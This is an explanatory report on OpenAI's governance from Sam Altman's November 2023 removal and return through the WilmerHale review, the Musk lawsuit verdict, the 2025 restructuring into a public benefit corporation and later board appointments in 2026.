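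Lightcap estimated in a text to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their OpenAI equity if everyone moved to Microsoft would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares, Heath reported. Nobody found out whether Microsoft would have paid that much or how many employees would have left. The Irish Times reported that the directors were at first prepared to test the employees' threat to leave. But Nadella had little reason to help them. He said on Monday that he would back Altman at either company and that Microsoft would benefit in both cases.

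Shear was chief executive but had little support from the investors and employees he needed. On Shear's first day, OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla called on him to quit, and other investors were exploring legal action against the board. Employees had another employer ready to hire them, so Shear's formal authority could not secure their cooperation.

### Whether destroying the company could serve the mission

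The employees' most damaging accusation was that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed the substance of this in his deposition but attributed the remark to Toner alone. He testified that executives told the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it even more directly than that.

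Toner's remark is defensible as a statement about the nonprofit's purpose. The directors owed their duties to the mission, and a charity that could never let its subsidiary fail would have little control over it. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but in November 2023 he thought the answer was "definitely" no.

The facts at the time favored Sutskever. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board to supervise them. To justify that outcome, the directors would have had to show that Altman was more dangerous at OpenAI than at Microsoft, and they had not shown this to anyone whose cooperation they needed.

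Sutskever changed sides on Monday, hours after the board had sent staff the memo with his signature. He posted his regret on X and signed the employees' letter. In his deposition, he said he had withdrawn his support for the firing "[b]ecause I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority of the four directors, so the board kept its legal power, but it had lost the support of the only director who worked at the company.

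### The agreement in principle

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced on X that it had reached "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, with an initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. "We are collaborating to figure out the details," it added, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. OpenAI did not say who "we" were. It also did not withdraw the charge that Altman had lacked candor, explain why he could now lead the company despite it, or mention Shear or his promised investigation.

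On X, Shear welcomed the agreement after "~72 very intense hours of work" and called it the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".

Neither of the directors' interim CEO appointments lasted, but Altman still needed their agreement to return. Under the bylaws, only they could elect new directors or restore him as chief executive. This gave them some influence over the terms of his return, even though nearly all the staff opposed them. The employees had called on the board to resign, yet D'Angelo kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman joined the new initial board.

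## The November 29 post, the new board and the promised review

Eight days after the agreement in principle, OpenAI made Altman's return official in a blog post titled "Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board." The post contained a long message from Altman and a shorter one from Taylor, both sent to staff that afternoon. Neither man mentioned the accusation that directors had made against Altman on November 17, even to withdraw or answer it. Altman called the crisis "an unclear and unprecedented situation", and Taylor called it "the recent events".

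### The two messages

Altman spent most of his message thanking people. He wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and had "zero ill will" towards him. Sutskever would leave the board, and they were still discussing his future at OpenAI. Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for helping to find a solution that "best serves the mission", and Shear for playing a "key and constructive role". He also thanked Microsoft's executives, who had been "ready to welcome all of us if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". This suggests that Altman had mainly wanted to return to OpenAI, with the move to Microsoft as a fallback.

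He also thanked Will Hurd, who had left the board in May, for putting his life on hold during the crisis, along with Taylor, Summers and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Altman did not say what Hurd had done. But if Hurd was helping to bring Altman back, he would probably have voted against the removal if he had still been on the board.

"Now that we're through all of this, we didn't lose a single employee," Altman wrote. But several people had left during the crisis. Brockman had resigned and come back, and earlier in the message Altman had thanked three researchers for having "rejoined". His claim was therefore about who worked at OpenAI once the crisis was over.

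Altman's three priorities were research and safety, which he and Murati would lead; products and customers; and the board's own work. He gave the third to Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, who would recruit more directors, improve the governance structure and oversee an independent review. He wanted this done "so everyone can be confident in the stability of OpenAI" and did not mention finding out whether the prior board had been right about him.

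Taylor made three similar promises on the board's behalf. The directors would build a larger board with experience "from technology to safety to policy". They would stabilize the organization, in part by setting up an independent committee to oversee the review. And they would improve the governance structure so that "all stakeholders" could trust that OpenAI would "continue to thrive".

### Whom the board serves

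On November 17, the prior board had described its duty as advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the Charter. Taylor quoted the mission in full in his first paragraph, but his list of stakeholders was "users, customers, employees, partners, and community members", most of whom deal with OpenAI directly. He did not list humanity, the mission's beneficiary. He did not name investors either, although "partners" would cover Microsoft.

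Taylor wanted these groups to trust that the company would survive and do well. His message was hard to reconcile with Toner's view that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He probably saw no conflict between OpenAI's success and the mission, and he did not discuss what the board would do if one arose. Neither he nor Altman used the word "nonprofit" or mentioned the Charter, although the previous board had relied on both to explain its authority.

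None of this changed the directors' legal duties, which came from Delaware law and the nonprofit's certificate. Nearly all the employees Taylor was writing to had threatened to quit, so he had good reason to tell them that the new directors would consider their interests.

### The initial board

Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO* noted that D'Angelo had kept his seat, so the prior board had not conceded completely. His staying also meant that one member of the initial board had heard the case against Altman firsthand.

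Altman lost his positions as CEO and board member on November 17 and regained only the first when he returned. This was a real but temporary concession. For the next three months, he answered to a board on which he had no vote, while two of its three members oversaw a review of his removal.

Microsoft's new seat let a non-voting observer attend meetings and hear what the directors were considering. This made another surprise like the one on November 17 less likely, but the nonprofit's directors still made every decision. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* had reported negotiations over representation for Microsoft or other large investors, so Microsoft may have hoped for more. It gave up the seat in July 2024.

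CNBC also contrasted the previous board's academics and researchers with the new directors' business and technology backgrounds. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, since Summers was a Harvard professor and D'Angelo had served on both boards. But nobody on the new initial board specialized in AI safety.

### The review

On December 8, Taylor added an update to the November 29 post. He and Summers had formed the committee to oversee the review, interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin of WilmerHale.

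The committee was independent in that neither member had worked for OpenAI or taken part in the removal. But both had joined the board under the agreement that restored Altman, and Altman had publicly thanked them for their help. Taylor had also told staff on November 29, before the committee had chosen an investigator, that the board was "thrilled" to have Altman back. In the committee's favor, Taylor and Summers later wrote that the prior board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, so they were not simply Altman's candidates.

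OpenAI announced the end of the review on March 8, 2024. WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives. The committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed "full confidence" in both.

Taylor called the board's conclusion unanimous. This probably meant that three people agreed, since OpenAI named only D'Angelo, Summers and Taylor as current directors. Summers and Taylor had made the recommendation themselves. D'Angelo had signed the November 19 memo defending Altman's removal, and OpenAI did not explain how he had come to support Altman's leadership.

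In the same post, OpenAI announced the first results of Taylor's other promises. Three directors joined the board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and general counsel; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman also regained his seat. Fortune reported that Brockman would rejoin the board too, but OpenAI announced only Altman's return.

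The board also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more committees, including one for OpenAI's mission. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these work. In a May letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that it understood the new board had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts, including his, but that OpenAI had disclosed no details.

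### Whether the findings fit together

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings that was a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 post "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". It also found that the prior board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The finding that the directors had discretion to remove Altman is consistent with the finding that his conduct "did not mandate" removal, because the bylaws let them remove him without obliging them to. But the findings cover only whether the removal was allowed and whether it was required. Most decisions to dismiss a chief executive are allowed but not required, and the committee published no answer to the useful question in such cases, which is whether the directors had good reasons.

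A statement can accurately recount why directors acted even if they were mistaken about the facts. WilmerHale's finding of accuracy therefore clears the prior board of inventing a pretext, but it does not establish that Altman misled the board. The summary attributes the removal to a "breakdown in trust" between the two sides, which does not settle who was to blame.

The November 17 post and WilmerHale's findings are harder to reconcile on the process. In the post, the directors described "a deliberative review process". WilmerHale found that they had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's later testimony supports this finding. WilmerHale's findings are consistent only if the post was accurate about the "decision and rationales" but not about how the directors reached them, a distinction missing from the summary.

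WilmerHale also found that the prior board had expected the removal to ease "internal management challenges". The directors had not mentioned any on November 17, so their statement may have been accurate but incomplete.

WilmerHale found that the board's decision to remove Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Lightcap had told staff much the same. McCauley's later testimony about safety reviews casts doubt on both statements, because a board that cannot trust reports about safety reviews has a safety problem even if every product turns out to be safe.

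### The lack of a written report

Toner complained in 2024 that OpenAI had not published the full results of the review, according to The Decoder. Taylor and Summers defended the review in The Economist that May, citing the number of interviews and documents it covered and pointing out that Toner and McCauley had taken part. They also repeated the finding that concerns about the pace of AI development had not caused Altman's removal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

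In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the inquiry had not produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of the magazine's investigation. This fits OpenAI's March 2024 statement that WilmerHale had "briefed the Special Committee several times".

If there was no report, OpenAI could not have answered Toner's complaint by publishing one, and the public has the findings only in a summary that WilmerHale's client released. The directors who joined in March 2024 also could not have checked that summary against a report by the firm, though they could have asked its lawyers for a briefing.

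Companies often have reasons to avoid a written report, such as protecting witnesses or keeping it from opponents in a lawsuit. The prior board had kept its reasons for firing Altman private partly to protect Murati. But Taylor had promised a structure that stakeholders could trust, and the review gave them a conclusion without the evidence for it, much as employees had complained the prior board had done.

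### What the court decided

The 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman put much of the missing evidence on the public record but produced no ruling on Altman's removal. Musk claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had sued too late. They "didn't make it past the first question on the verdict form", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

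The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors did not consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or OpenAI's defense that Musk's own conduct barred his claims. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

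The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had been candid. A decision on the merits might not have settled it either, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's use of charitable assets, and Altman's removal was only part of the evidence. The testimony of Sutskever, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Altman remains useful because they gave it under oath and lawyers questioned them, but no court has decided which of them to believe.

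### The 2025 restructuring

Taylor's promise to improve the governance structure had its largest test in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit would have kept a large stake but lost control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding depend on removing the profit cap.

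OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both accepted a revised plan that October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now holds 26% of OpenAI Group PBC and a warrant for more shares. Microsoft holds 27%, and other investors and current and former employees hold 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and does not depend on its 26% stake.

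The table compares the two structures, using Fried and Reiter's account and the terms that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI.

| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Capped-profit LLC | Public benefit corporation with no profit cap |
| Source of nonprofit control | Ownership of the company's general partner | Class N shares |
| Directors' duty when running the company | The mission first | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance of mission, profit and other interests |
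| Nonprofit's vetoes | None needed, since its board ran the company | Changes to the mission, sales of material assets and some other major decisions |
| Investors' power over directors | None | Holders of two-thirds of the non-Foundation votes can remove up to a third of directors in 12 months, but the Foundation appoints replacements |

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when it meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. In 2025, the committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, gained the right to attend all meetings of the company's board as an observer, though he cannot be a member. Microsoft had gained the right to observe the nonprofit's board in 2023.

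State officials secured most of these terms, and they insisted on the nonprofit control that the new board had been willing to give up. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by three scholars of nonprofit law, had warned that the business might put profit ahead of the charity's purpose and that "some government authority" needed to stay alert.

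### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use these powers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The nonprofit's directors did impose a decision in November 2023, when they dismissed the head of the business against the wishes of its investors, but they reversed it within days.

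Fried and Reiter, who study corporate law at Harvard, take nearly the opposite view from Weissman. They argue that the nonprofit's directors had full control in 2023, still have most of it, and could do too much with it. They compare these directors to the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, who could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the Ben & Jerry's directors announced they would stop sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream.

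Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI: the directors put investors at risk and also set back their own mission, because Altman stayed while safety-minded colleagues, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left. The claim about the mission is weaker because it assumes that the directors acted at least partly to make OpenAI safer. WilmerHale disputed this in its findings, and Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have had other motives. They also thank Summers, who was not a neutral reader, for comments on their paper.

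They are more persuasive on the law. Delaware's statute protects directors of a public benefit corporation as long as their balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. Investors would struggle to win a lawsuit against directors who put the mission before profit, but the same freedom lets directors put profit first on any matter that does not involve safety or security. Before the final terms were set, Not For Private Gain had warned that directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate gave them one. The attorneys general obtained such a duty only for safety and security. Fried and Reiter expect those issues to arise in many AI projects, which would make the duty broad, though someone still has to decide when it applies.

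At first, every director of the company was also a director of the Foundation. To veto the company's plans, the Foundation would therefore have needed its directors to oppose what most of them had approved as company directors. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2025) describes how nonprofits control other large businesses, including Novo Nordisk and Ikea. But critics told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Novo Nordisk Foundation has a fully independent board. California requires directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards to take annual training on their duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

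The 2025 terms also do not address employees' threats to leave, which defeated the prior board. That board had all the legal power it needed but, as the Alliance for Justice put it, did not anticipate "the effective power of employees." Employees can still leave, and many now hold shares without a profit cap.

Much therefore depends on who the directors are. Fortune (2025) reported that Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The other two members of the initial board, Taylor and D'Angelo, were still directors in July 2026, when the board grew to ten, according to 金融界's *OpenAI新增两名金融资深董事，董事会扩至10人，IPO步伐再加快* (2026). The two new directors run the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointments to a possible stock market listing. In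 an April 2026 opinion column, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw "little chance of another dramatic termination".

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop a standard method for training language models on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Delaware had required the Foundation to have, by late October 2026, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. If Christiano stays off that board, he and Kolter meet the requirement.
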